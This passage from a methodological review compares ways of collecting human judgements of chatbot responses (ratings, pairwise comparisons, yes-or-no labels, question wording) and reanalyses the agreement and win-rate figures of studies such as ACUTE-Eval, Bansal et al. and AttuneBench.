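On average, comparisons produced more agreement than ratings among the developers, less among the students, and about the same among the crowdworkers. The difference also varied widely depending on the quality being judged. The crowdworkers' alpha for overall quality was 0.47 with comparisons and 0.29 with ratings, but for how informative the chatbot was, it was 0.19 with comparisons and 0.41 with ratings. The smaller groups judged so few pairs twice that a few different answers could change their results.

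Finch and colleagues also measured how far apart each group placed the chatbots. The results varied less between groups for ratings than for comparisons, so the researchers recommend ratings. The developers differed most from the other groups and tended to see larger gaps between chatbots. But some of the variation in comparisons may be noise, since the developers made only 72 comparisons against 177 ratings, and small samples can make similar groups look different. The study also used different measures of effect size for ratings and comparisons.

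### One response or two in the middle of a conversation

Smith and colleagues had crowdworkers either compare responses or mark single ones, turn by turn while chatting, so that both formats judged the same unit. The workers who marked single responses also rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. Other workers compared two finished conversations using an existing method, ACUTE-Eval. The table shows how often BlenderBot, the expected winner, beat each of its three rivals on the preference question.

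| How the rival differed | Comparing responses | Yes or no for each response | Comparing conversations | Rating conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum response length | 74% | 55% | 77% | 58% |
| Much smaller model | 49% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| No training on dialogue | 93% | 64% | 70% | 71% |

No method was best in every case. Both kinds of comparison were far more sensitive to response length than either kind of single judgement. The lack of dialogue training was most noticeable when workers compared responses during their own conversation. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is more obvious to the person who has just written the message than to someone reading the exchange later.

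The percentages for responses measure different things, though. For comparisons, they are the share of conversations won, while for yes-or-no marks they are the share of repeated samples in which BlenderBot scored higher. The researchers also left out the first turn for one format and the first two for the other, because those settings best separated the models.

The raw answers allow a fairer test. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate, from two models' yes rates, the win rate that the same raters should produce when comparing their responses. The next table lists these predicted win rates for all turns, assuming independent noise and the same threshold for both models.

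| How the rival differed | Yes rate, BlenderBot and rival | Win rate implied by the yes rates | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum response length | 70% and 71% | 49% | 63% |
| Much smaller model | 70% and 65% | 54% | 48% |
| No training on dialogue | 70% and 55% | 61% | 80% |

Both formats favour BlenderBot over the model without dialogue training, but pairwise comparison does so much more strongly. Noise shared by a worker's impressions of the two replies, such as the worker's mood, could explain part of this difference, but those impressions would need a correlation of about 0.9 to raise the win rate from 61% to 80%. Workers may also have spotted nonsense more easily when they saw it next to a sensible reply.

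Shared noise cannot explain the length result, because the yes rates were nearly equal. Workers who compared replies must have responded to something that hardly affected the yes-or-no marks. BlenderBot had to produce at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply, while its copy had no such minimum. Someone who reads a short, sensible reply on its own cannot know what a longer one would have added, and may well mark it as good enough. When the longer reply appears beside it, the reader can quickly see the difference in length and any detail the short one lacks.

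The workers' written reasons fit this account. Words typical of their reasons for choosing BlenderBot included "information", "detailed" and "longer", while "simple", "short" and "direct" were typical for the copy. Workers had to justify every choice, which may itself have drawn their attention to length, since length is an easy reason to give.

Length did affect some of the yes-or-no answers. Workers marked 44% of BlenderBot's replies as interesting, against 35% for the copy. Those rates imply a 57% win rate for BlenderBot, but it won 68% of the time when workers chose the more interesting of two replies. Workers who saw one reply at a time found the longer ones more interesting but no more engaging, while those who saw two side by side favoured the longer ones on both measures.

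The apparent reversal for model size is weak evidence. Each comparison used about 39 conversations on average, so a win rate of 49% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. BlenderBot also won only 26% of first replies against the smaller model, which more often began with "Hi" or "Hello".

Workers who compared responses answered one question, about which reply they would prefer in a long conversation. Those who saw single responses marked whether each was engaging, human-like or interesting, with all three questions on screen together. Smith and colleagues think this layout helped workers tell the three qualities apart. The layout also saved time. Rating single responses took 8.8 hours of work for two models and covered all three questions, while comparing responses took 5.7 hours per question.

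### When ratings and choices disagree about the same pair

The two formats can produce different win rates because raters judge individual pairs differently in each or because the answers are counted differently. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked at individual pairs. Thirteen crowdworkers rated 1,000 responses from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with "equal" as a third option. Four workers judged each item. The researchers combined the answers of three of them, found which response in each pair had the higher rating, and checked whether the direct comparison gave the same result.

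| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Human raters' answers in the two formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. The paper's introduction puts this at 58%, but its detailed results show that 58% is the figure for GPT-3.5, a language model that judged responses in both formats.

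Ties account for most of the disagreement between the two formats. In 45.0% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

Ratings produced more ties than comparisons did (41% against 31%). About 80% of responses scored above 4, and many received the maximum of 7, so raters had little room to show that one good response was better than another. Rounding may also have added ties. When the researchers measured agreement between workers, they rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 5⅔ and 6⅓ would have counted as equal.

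Some of this disagreement may come from differences between people rather than from the format. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth worker's comparisons against the combined verdict of the other three, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time (40.6 plus half of 45.0). One worker's answers are noisier than the combined verdict of three, so the format may still add some disagreement. But much of the 59.4% disagreement between ratings and comparisons would probably have appeared even if both groups had made comparisons.

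People do not always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

Bansal and colleagues also collected 1–7 scores for two responses shown together. In 58% of 500 pairs, these scores implied a different preference from the scores given to each response separately, although the scale was the same. Replacing a scale with a choice is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the mismatch between scores and choices. The remaining explanations are the side-by-side display and ordinary noise.

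Length had no visible effect on the comparisons, unlike in the experiment by Smith and colleagues. The preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. All came from the same model, Alpaca-7B, with the same maximum length, so neither side of a pair was consistently longer. Showing two responses together does not by itself make raters choose the longer one.

The format people used to judge responses also affected which reward model seemed better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses, unselected Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time, picks based on ratings won 39.2%, and picks based on comparisons won 45.1%. When people rated responses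 instead, picks based on ratings gained 5.0 percentage points over unselected responses, and picks based on comparisons gained 4.3.

Each format favoured the model trained on it, but the evidence is much stronger for comparisons. The comparison-trained model led by 5.9 points under comparison, while the ratings-trained model led by only 0.7 points under ratings, which is well within the sampling error for 553 instructions. It is safer to say that the comparison-trained model's lead disappeared under ratings.

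This experiment tested seven-point scales. Yes-or-no questions would probably produce even more ties. If raters said yes to every response that scored above 4, about 80% of answers would be yes, and two unrelated responses would get the same answer 68% of the time.

### Eight texts and five raters per method

One comparison of formats did ask some raters yes-or-no questions about the same qualities that others judged by comparing two texts. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, tested six methods at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS. Four were numerical: answering yes, no or "I don't know"; comparing two texts; rating texts from 1 to 5; and picking the best and worst of four texts. The other two were interviews and written comments. Twenty people took part, five for each numerical method.

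All the texts answered the question "Why are listening tests conducted?" from a short passage about audio research. The researchers chose one good and one bad answer from each of four language models. Participants judged them on ten criteria, including correctness, completeness and readability.

| Model | Yes answers, out of 100 | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 333 |
| Llama-2-70B | 53 | 226 |
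| Luminous Base | 51 | 249 |
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 215 |

Both formats ranked GPT-4 first and Mistral last, but they differed on second place. Llama led Luminous by only two yes answers, so a single participant could have reversed that order. The agreement on first place is not very informative either, because GPT-4's lead came from its bad text, which was still a proper answer, while the other models' bad texts were nonsense (one contained only the letters A to E). Both formats ranked the same five coherent texts above the same three broken ones, and neither ranked a GPT-4 text first.

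Yes-or-no raters took 33 minutes on average, and those who compared pairs of texts took 61. Each comparison was quicker, at about 13 seconds against 24 for a yes-or-no answer, but comparing required more answers because eight texts form 28 pairs. Three of the five people who compared texts found the task tedious or exhausting, and some participants began to skim. Two of the five yes-or-no raters wanted an option such as "partly true".

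Popp and colleagues used the differences they observed to estimate how many people a study would need to tell the four models apart. Comparison would need fewer people than yes-or-no judgement (299 against 382) but would cost more (about €3,670 against €2,490). Ratings from 1 to 5 would need only 32 people and cost €169. These estimates are rough because they are based on five people per method.

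### Users' ratings and experts' choices

Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, compared users' ratings with experts' choices. They used 3,608 conversations about films between users and Gunrock, the chatbot that won Amazon's Alexa Prize in 2018. At the end, each user rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to talk to it again, and 44% gave it a 5. Two researchers then compared about 400 pairs of conversations, judging which one in each pair would make them more likely to come back if they were the user.

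Among the pairs that the experts could decide, their choice contradicted the users' ratings about a third of the time. The rate depended on how far apart the two ratings were.

| Gap between the users' ratings | Pairs in which the experts preferred the lower-rated conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

A one-point gap between the two ratings predicted the experts' choice barely better than chance. The ratings usually came from different people, who may have used the scale differently.

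The experts agreed closely with each other (kappa of 0.83), but two colleagues with similar training may share a standard that users do not, so their agreement doesn't show that their choices better reflect what users enjoyed. In the follow-up to ABC-Eval, the developers also agreed closely among themselves but differed from other groups about how far apart the chatbots were.

The study changed both the rater and the format, and changing the rater alone was enough to cause disagreement. An expert used the same 1–5 scale to rate 50 conversations that users had given a 5, and gave 27 of them a 4 or less. Liang and colleagues treat the users' ratings as noisy and the experts' choices as the standard, but the results would look much the same if users and experts valued different things.

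### Evidence from newer models

More recent studies repeat parts of these experiments. In 2025, Dsouza and Kovatchev found no clear advantage for comparison. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a 2026 study of images, found slightly higher agreement for comparisons than for preferences derived from ratings (kappa of 0.373 versus 0.306).

Ties remain a large source of disagreement with newer models. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of the disagreements one person called a tie while the other chose a side. When both chose a side, agreement averaged a kappa of 0.68. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters gave an overall preference for each of 23 pairs and then answered questions about particular attributes. Agreement on individual pairs ranged from 40% to 100% for preferences and from 58% to 100% for attributes. The researchers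 had picked 21 of the pairs because language models disagreed about them, so these ranges do not describe agreement on ordinary responses.

As chatbots improve, differences between them can also become harder to detect with yes-or-no questions. Errors of common sense appeared in about 15–20% of responses in the ABC-Eval study. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 15% and 20%, researchers need about 900 labelled responses per chatbot. If both rates were a fifteenth as high, they would need about 16,000. Ranking current chatbots with yes-or-no labels could therefore take many more responses than it did in 2022, though the labels would still show how often each chatbot fails.

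### What the experiments support together

None of these experiments changed only the format. A clean test would show the same kind of raters the same single responses, ask about one quality in the same words, give both formats equal training and rating time, and treat ties alike. For ABC-Eval's labels, raters answered narrower questions about smaller units and received more training, so the higher agreement on those labels doesn't contradict signal detection theory or show that a yes-or-no question about overall quality would work better than a comparison.

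Some differences between the formats should shrink as researchers collect more answers. The disputed second place at Fraunhofer and the reversal for model size are both small enough to be noise. Smith and colleagues' length result is harder to dismiss, since one model won 63% of comparisons even though the yes rates were almost equal. If people value extra detail only when they can see what the other response left out, more data would not close this gap. A developer would then have to decide whether it matters more how people judge responses side by side or alone, and most users see one response at a time.

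## Asking people what a chatbot did and what they wanted it to do

The experiments so far asked raters what a chatbot had done, or which response was better, but not what they had wanted it to do. Lubrano and colleagues, who released AttuneBench in May 2026, asked the same people all three questions. Eleven people in the United States held 200 conversations with chatbots on topics such as debt, siblings, breakups and sleep, then went back and annotated their own turns. (The project's website, *How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?*, puts the number of participants at 12, but the paper lists 11, and their conversations add up to 200.)

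The researchers told participants to talk about real experiences rather than play a role. At the start of each conversation, the system connected the participant at random to one of eight chatbots without revealing which. GPT-4o mini was the chatbot in 119 of the 200 conversations. Three participants held 128 of the conversations, so their tastes strongly influence the results.

### One turn, step by step

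One participant told the chatbot about a TikTok comment saying that couples who start dating young are more likely to divorce. The comment scared them because it described their own relationship. Suppose the chatbot explained why early relationships often fail, then suggested talking to the boyfriend. That reply and the answers below are invented, but the steps are from AttuneBench.

1. The participant checks the emotions tagged for the turn, such as "scared" or "nervous".
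2. A language model suggests which of 35 yes-or-no questions apply to the turn, and the participant can change the selection. The participant answers each question twice, once for the actual response and once for their preference. For "Did the model provide explanations or reasoning?" the answers might be yes and no. For "Did the response acknowledge emotional content in your message?" they might be no and yes.
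3. A language model uses those answers to write a second response.
4. The participant drafts the response they would have liked best.
5. The participant compares the original response, the rewrite and their own version on four questions. These come from a set of 15 and vary from turn to turn. Examples are "Which feels less dismissive?", "Which helps you feel steadier?" and "Which response avoids pushing too hard?"

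The paper also calls the participant's own version "human-edited", so some participants may have started from existing text.

The researchers expected each task to take 30 to 90 minutes. Participants often preferred shorter conversations, and 162 of the 200 conversations had only five or six turns. *Introducing AttuneBench*, the project's announcement, reports more than 50,000 annotations in total, or about 250 per conversation.

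### What the second answer adds

Each pair of yes-or-no answers has four possible outcomes.

| Did the response do this? | Did the user want it? | What a developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Keep the behaviour |
| Yes | No | Avoid it in situations like this |
| No | Yes | Add it |
| No | No | Continue to leave it out |

In the example, the two mismatches show the developer that the response should drop the explanation and acknowledge the fear. If the participant had only chosen their own version over the original, the developer would know that the original was worse but would have to guess why, because the two texts probably also differ in length, tone and content. A mismatch can also reveal a fault when there is no better response to compare with.

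The yes-or-no answers don't show how much each behaviour matters. A user may still prefer a response with several mismatches, because people weigh its qualities differently. Developers still need the overall preference to know which faults to fix first.

AttuneBench's design can be used to test the double label. If the mismatches identify the right changes, participants should usually prefer the rewrite to the original. The paper's chart of win rates can't show whether they do, because it reports which responses the tested models chose. The chart also uses the same ranking for every turn, with the participant's version best and the original worst, whatever the participant chose.

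If a language model suggests the questions, and most of them are about things the response did, participants will have fewer chances to report behaviour they wanted but didn't get. They can write questions about missing behaviour themselves, but that adds work to an already long task.

The 15 comparison questions also ask about particular qualities, but they may not provide the same diagnosis. When Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, analysed people's ratings of chatbots, a single statistical factor explained 65% of the variation across five rating questions. This suggests that people mostly recorded one overall sense of which model they preferred. If AttuneBench's participants did the same, many of them answered "Which feels less dismissive?" by naming the response they liked best. A question about a concrete behaviour is less open to this, since a response either contains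 a follow-up question or doesn't.

Some researchers let experts decide which behaviours are desirable. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, gives each of 809 measures of behaviour a fixed label, beneficial or harmful. An LLM judge checks for the behaviours in simulated conversations. Across ten models, the beneficial behaviours appeared in 68.7% of evaluations, and the models avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. When human experts reviewed a set of cases, the majority agreed with the judge in 83.3% of them (kappa = 0.667).

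Judging a behaviour the same way for every user works well when the behaviour would harm almost anyone. But this approach can't account for one user wanting advice and another only wanting to be heard, and a simulated conversation has no real user to ask.

### Three people predicting a participant's answers

Lubrano and colleagues also ran a pilot to see how well people could predict the participants' answers. Three annotators read seven of the conversations and predicted the preferred-behaviour answers and the comparisons. They didn't predict the observed-behaviour answers, so the pilot has no agreement figure for those questions, which require the least opinion.

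On average, two annotators gave the same answer to 74.6% of the preferred-behaviour questions and 57.6% of the comparisons. To see whether luck explains the difference, the formula for kappa can be rearranged to give the agreement expected by chance:

Pe = (Po − κ) / (1 − κ)

For annotators 1 and 2 on preferred behaviour, this is (0.764 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or 58%.

| Annotators | Preferred behaviour: agreement | Kappa | Implied chance | Comparisons: agreement | Kappa | Implied chance |
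|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 76.4% | 0.44 | 58% | 61.2% | 0.21 | 51% |
| 1 and 3 | 70.9% | 0.38 | 53% | 49.1% | −0.02 | 50% |
| 2 and 3 | 76.6% | 0.51 | 52% | 62.6% | 0.23 | 51% |

Chance agreement averages about 54% for preferred behaviour and 51% for comparisons. This difference of less than 4 points is too small for the overall base rate to explain why annotators' raw agreement was 17 points higher on the yes-or-no questions.

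The base rates of individual questions could still be part of the reason, because each kappa covers many questions. Suppose nearly everyone wants an appropriate tone and hardly anyone wants a moral judgement. The yes answers to one question balance the no answers to the other, so the overall base rate is near 50% and chance agreement looks low. But two annotators could agree on almost every answer without knowing anything about the participant. Six of AttuneBench's 35 questions contain the word "appropriate", "overly" or "excessive", and what a user would want in those cases is usually fairly clear.

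This effect could be large enough to account for the whole gap. If half the questions had obvious answers and annotators were right 60% of the time on the rest, each annotator would be right 80% of the time overall. Two annotators would then agree on 76% of all answers but only 52% of the harder ones, which is lower than their agreement on comparisons. The 80% figure is close to the pilot's results, in which annotators correctly predicted between 74% and 81% of the participants' preferred-behaviour answers. A separate kappa for each question would show whether something like this happened. The participants' annotations are public, so researchers can at least count how often participants said yes to each question.

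The paper attributes the annotators' low agreement on comparisons to genuine differences in preference. But the annotators were predicting another person's choices, so two with opposite tastes would still have agreed if both had predicted correctly. Annotator 1 was right about 50% of the comparisons, no better than guessing, while annotators 2 and 3 were right about 72% and 63%. The pilot therefore shows that a participant's choices were hard to predict, but it gives little indication of how often three people would agree when stating their own preferences.

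Annotator 3 happened to have been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, they reproduced 80.5% of their own preferred-behaviour answers but only 60.0% of their own comparisons, even though they had written one of the three responses. They did no better than in the other six conversations, where they correctly predicted 63.6% of the comparisons. This is one person and one conversation, but it suggests that the comparisons were hard to predict partly because participants' choices were unstable, as people's choices also were in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

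The pilot also had only seven conversations, each with at least five turns and four comparisons per turn. That makes at least 140 comparisons, but the four from each turn are all about the same three responses. Different annotators could easily have produced a different gap.

### Eleven models predicting the same answers

Lubrano and colleagues built AttuneBench mainly to test language models. Each of 11 models read the conversations turn by turn and predicted the participants' answers. The table shows how often the models were right.

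| Model | Observed behaviour | Preferred behaviour | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | 76.7% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 77.4% | 63.7% |
| MiMo-v2-Pro | 84.9% | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 80.2% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 82.1% | 53.8% |
| Mistral Large | 86.2% | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 79.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | 81.8% | 50.3% |
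| GPT-5.4 | 83.9% | 79.9% | 47.0% |
| Grok 4 | 83.6% | 77.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85.9% | 81.7% | 45.0% |

Every model predicted observed behaviour better than preferred behaviour, by 3.0 to 7.6 percentage points. *Introducing AttuneBench* concludes that a model can accurately read what happened in a conversation but still miss what the user wanted. That is plausible, because the evidence for observed behaviour is in the text, while users may never say what they want. But the models received the observed-behaviour questions worded from an observer's point of view ("in the HP's message", where HP stands for human participant) and the preferred-behaviour questions worded from the participant's ("in your message"). Some of the gap may come from this difference. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to ask both types of question in both phrasings.

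The scores on preferred behaviour are also hard to interpret without knowing how often participants wanted something different from what they got. Suppose a model is right about observed behaviour 85% of the time and repeats each answer when asked what the participant wanted. If participants wanted what they got on 93% of the questions, the model would score 80% on preferred behaviour. If they wanted what they got on 80% of the questions, it would score 71%. The models' scores on the two types of question rose and fell together from conversation to conversation (a correlation of 0.60), as they would if many of the answers were the same. Accuracy on only the questions where participants' two answers differed would be a better test, since those differences are the reason for asking both.

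The project's results page, *Analysis*, reports that Opus 4.6 does slightly better from the participant's point of view, with a gap of −2.1%. But the percentages beside that figure are 84.4% for the observer's view and 77.4% for the participant's, a gap of 7 points in the usual direction. The −2.1% matches a different measure in the paper, of whether a model favours its own draft over the participant's version.

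### Why the comparisons separated the models best

The models' scores range over 3 points for observed behaviour, 6 for preferred behaviour and almost 20 for comparisons. *Analysis* also measures the share of variation in scores between conversations that is associated with the choice of model, which is 2% for observed behaviour, 5% for preferred behaviour and 17% for comparisons. These figures seem to cover only nine of the models, without GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. An LLM judge's grades for the models' own draft responses separated the models even better, at 30%, but they measure the judge's opinion, not the participants'.

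Finch and colleagues used ABC-Eval to test whether raters' answers could separate chatbots by the quality of their responses, whereas AttuneBench separates models by how well they predict raters' answers. A question format could be very good for one purpose and poor for the other, so the AttuneBench results don't show that comparisons would rank the original chatbots more reliably than yes-or-no questions.

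Whether the weakest models did worse than guessing depends on which figure for chance is right. *Analysis* gives 33.3%, as if each answer were a choice among three responses, while the paper treats 50% as chance. The paper also reports Kendall's tau, which measures how well a model's ranking of the three responses matches the participant's and is zero when there is no relationship. The models with a tau near zero have comparison scores near 50%, which supports the paper's figure. Five models have a negative average tau, so they tended to rank the responses in the opposite order to the participants.

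The participant's own version may partly explain the wide range and the low scores. Participants had just written down what they wanted to hear, so they probably chose that version often. A model that can identify human writing or tends to choose it would then score well without understanding the participant, while one that tends to choose polished machine-written text could score below 50%. Opus 4.6, which came second on comparisons, was the only model that slightly favoured the participants' versions over its own drafts. Leaving out every comparison that involves the participant's version would show how much of the Opus models' lead remains.

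### Are the two abilities opposed?

Opus 4.7 came first on comparisons and last on preferred behaviour, while Opus 4.6 came second and second to last. The paper describes the two abilities as inversely related, based on a correlation of −0.097 across all 2,200 combinations of a model and a conversation, and one of −0.36 across the 11 models' average scores.

Both correlations are weak evidence. A correlation of −0.097 means one score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. The paper's p-value of below 0.001 treats the 2,200 results as independent, although they come from only 200 conversations and 11 people. With 200 independent results, the p-value would be about 0.17. The correlation of −0.36 across 11 models has a p-value of about 0.28. Without the two Opus models, it becomes +0.17, so the apparent opposition depends entirely on one model family.

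The results for that family are more solid. An Opus model predicted comparisons best for seven of the 11 participants. Opus 4.7 was worse than Mistral Large at predicting preferred behaviour for all 11, according to the paper's figures for each participant, although its text says nine. A model can therefore be good at one task and relatively poor at the other, but the data don't show that improving at one generally makes a model worse at the other.

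A shifted threshold could produce this pattern, because a model that predicts "yes, they wanted that" too readily, or not readily enough, loses accuracy on yes-or-no questions but not on comparisons. Under signal detection theory, with yes and no equally common, a model with Mistral Large's 82.7% would drop to Opus 4.7's 76.7% if its threshold moved by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, even though it could still tell wanted from unwanted behaviour equally well. Comparing how often each model predicted yes with how often participants said yes would test this explanation.

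Another experiment in the paper suggests that Opus 4.7's low score isn't purely a failure to understand what people want. The researchers gave the models each participant's psychological profile for 25 conversations. Opus 4.7 then correctly predicted 69.5% of comparisons, the highest score of any model in any setting, but its accuracy on preferred behaviour fell by 7.4 points. Its accuracy on observed behaviour was 77.0%, compared with 84.3% on the full set without profiles. Knowing someone's personality shouldn't make it harder to see whether a response asked a question, so the way the model filled in its yes-or-no answers probably changed too. Another of the model's scores collapsed in the same setting, which the researchers attribute to a problem with output format.

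Models that were better at predicting preferred behaviour also tended to write drafts that matched it, though the correlation was modest (0.245). Accuracy on comparisons had almost no correlation with how well the drafts matched preferred behaviour (−0.041). The scoring method may explain part of the first correlation, because the researchers scored both the predictions and the drafts against the same preferred-behaviour answers.

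## How the wording of the question changes the answers

A change of phrasing may have affected the models' scores on AttuneBench, and survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in wording can alter people's answers. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) has the most direct test of this with chatbots. It introduced the method of comparing two finished conversations that Smith and colleagues later used. Li, Weston and Roller had found no systematic experiments on how to phrase such questions, so they ran one.

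### Thirteen wordings for four qualities

Li and colleagues hand-picked two pairs of conversations. Each pair had one conversation between two people and one between a person and a weak chatbot that often repeated itself, chosen so that the human speaker ought to win. The researchers tested ten wordings on one pair, in which strangers were getting to know each other, and the three wordings about knowledge on the other, in which the speakers discussed a topic in depth. They collected about 20 answers to each wording and measured agreement as the share of raters who gave the more common of the two answers.

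| Quality | Wording (longer ones shortened) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation? | 87.5% |
| Engaging | Which speaker do you think is more captivating? | 84.2% |
| Engaging | Which speaker is more engaging to talk to? | 82.5% |
| Interesting | If one is interesting and one boring, who is more interesting? | 86.7% |
| Interesting | Which speaker is more interesting to talk to? | 81.5% |
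| Interesting | Who would you rather talk to for fun? | 70.8% |
| Interesting | Which speaker is more boring to talk to? | 69.6% |
| Human | Which speaker sounds more human? | 76.9% |
| Human | Which speaker sounds more like a real person? | 76.9% |
| Human | If one is human and one a bot, which is human? | 71.4% |
| Knowledgeable | If one is knowledgeable and one ignorant, who is more knowledgeable? | 100% |
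| Knowledgeable | Which speaker is more knowledgeable? | 88.9% |
| Knowledgeable | Which speaker is more well-informed? | 85.0% |

The 17-point spread on interestingness isn't enough to establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that poor phrasing can lead to much lower agreement, though the conclusion may be true. With 20 answers per wording, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the best and worst wordings runs from about −8 to +42 points. Picking out the best and worst after seeing the results also exaggerates the difference. If all four wordings had a true rate of 77%, their average, the highest and lowest results would typically be about 19 points apart by chance. The researchers would have needed about 90 answers per wording for the usual 80% chance of detecting a real 17-point difference. They would also have needed many pairs of conversations, because a wording that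 works well on one pair may not work well on another.

The measure of agreement also makes the figures look high. With two possible answers, the more common one always gets at least 50%, and it would get 59% on average if 20 people answered at random. The chance that two raters give the same answer is about 77% for the best wording of the question about interestingness and 58% for the worst.

### Why the most agreed-upon wording may not be the best

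Li and colleagues used the winning wordings in their remaining experiments and encouraged other researchers to do the same. They also warned that high agreement doesn't guarantee that crowdworkers understand a question as intended. Their test was unlikely to reveal such a misunderstanding, because a speaker who keeps repeating themselves is also less engaging, less interesting and less human. A question that led raters to look for repetition would have scored as well as one that measured interest. The published figures also show only the size of the majority, not which speaker it chose.

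To answer the winning question on engagement, raters must imagine a long conversation, although they have read only a short one. A speaker who is engaging for five minutes could become tiring over an hour. Smith and colleagues also asked about a long conversation in their preference question, but their results barely changed when they asked which reply was more interesting instead.

Asking about a different quality can change the result more. Li and colleagues compared human speakers with a chatbot that could look up facts in Wikipedia. The humans won 62% of comparisons when raters were asked who was more engaging, but only 47% when asked who was more knowledgeable. These results can both be right, since they concern different qualities. But it is risky to choose a wording only because raters agree more when they use it, since the new wording may shift their attention to a related quality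 and change which system wins.

Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, changed a question in a way that may have increased agreement between raters. In a pilot, 18 crowdworkers rated 40 replies to Twitter conversations on scales from 1 to 5. When they were asked how specific a reply was to its context, their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.12. The researchers suspected that the term was hard to understand, so in a second trial they asked "How common is the response?" and gave clearer explanations and examples, and kappa rose to 0.31.

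The improvement could come from the new question, the new examples or both. The two questions also measure different things. "My llama collects stamps" would be an uncommon reply to a question about dinner, but it isn't specific to that question. Raters may have agreed more because commonness is easier to judge, which doesn't help a researcher who needs to measure specificity. Lowe and colleagues eventually dropped both questions and asked only for an overall score.

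They also replaced a question about how much background knowledge the conversation required with a yes-or-no question, "Does the context make sense?" Agreement (kappa) was then above 0.9 for some pairs of raters and below 0.1 for most. Base rates could explain this split, because with only ten conversations, a single "no" could reduce a pair's kappa to zero.

### Positive and negative questions

Two of Li and colleagues' questions about interestingness differ by one word. Agreement was 81.5% when they asked which speaker was more interesting to talk to, and 69.6% when they asked which was more boring. The whole drop could be due to chance, or to about a fifth of raters misreading the second question and choosing the better speaker out of habit.

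The evidence from surveys is stronger, though it concerns public opinion and not chatbots. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television or asking whether it should "allow" them. Logically, a no to one question is a yes to the other, but the choice of verb affects how people answer. The paper also cites earlier work showing that questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts. If the same holds for chatbots, rewording should affect questions about which behaviour raters prefer more than questions about which behaviour they observed.

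One explanation, from signal detection theory, is that people use a different threshold for each word. Suppose raters' impressions of a response vary around its true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and they call the response helpful if their impression is above 0.5 and unhelpful if it is below −0.5. For a mediocre response with a true quality of 0, 31% will say yes to "Was the response helpful?" and 31% to "Was the response unhelpful?" A developer who asked only the second question and counted every no as "helpful" would report that 69% of raters found the response helpful, instead of 31%.

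### The tendency to say yes

Some people tend to answer yes whatever the question, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence or agreement bias. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because neither answer is a yes.

Suppose 10% of raters always say yes and the rest answer correctly. If 60% of a chatbot's responses contain a question, the measured rate will be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60, or 64%, which is close enough for most purposes. But if only 2% of responses are insulting, the measured rate will be nearly 12%, six times the true figure. The ranking of two chatbots won't change if the same raters judge both, but the difference between their yes rates will shrink by a tenth.

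Researchers can check for this bias by asking half the raters whether the response contained a question and the other half whether it was free of questions. In the example, 64% would say yes to the first and 46% to the second. Without the bias, these would add up to 100%, so the extra 10% is the share of raters who always say yes.

The results of ABC-Eval suggest that training and screening raters can keep the bias toward saying yes small. Its raters hardly ever marked a response as insulting, so few of them can have been saying yes automatically. Raters might also say no falsely if each yes leads to further questions. Kern and colleagues cite surveys in which people gave false answers to make the questionnaire shorter.

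### Vague words and observable behaviour

Raters may also disagree because they understand a word differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Asking the same raters again won't reveal the problem, because each can apply their own meaning consistently.

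One remedy is to replace the vague word with a behaviour that anyone can see. For example, in the two replies to the user whose sister forgot their birthday, response A offered sympathy and response B gave advice.

| Question | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Was the response helpful? | Yes, if helping means comforting | Yes, if helping means giving advice |
| Did the response suggest at least one thing the user could do? | No | Yes |

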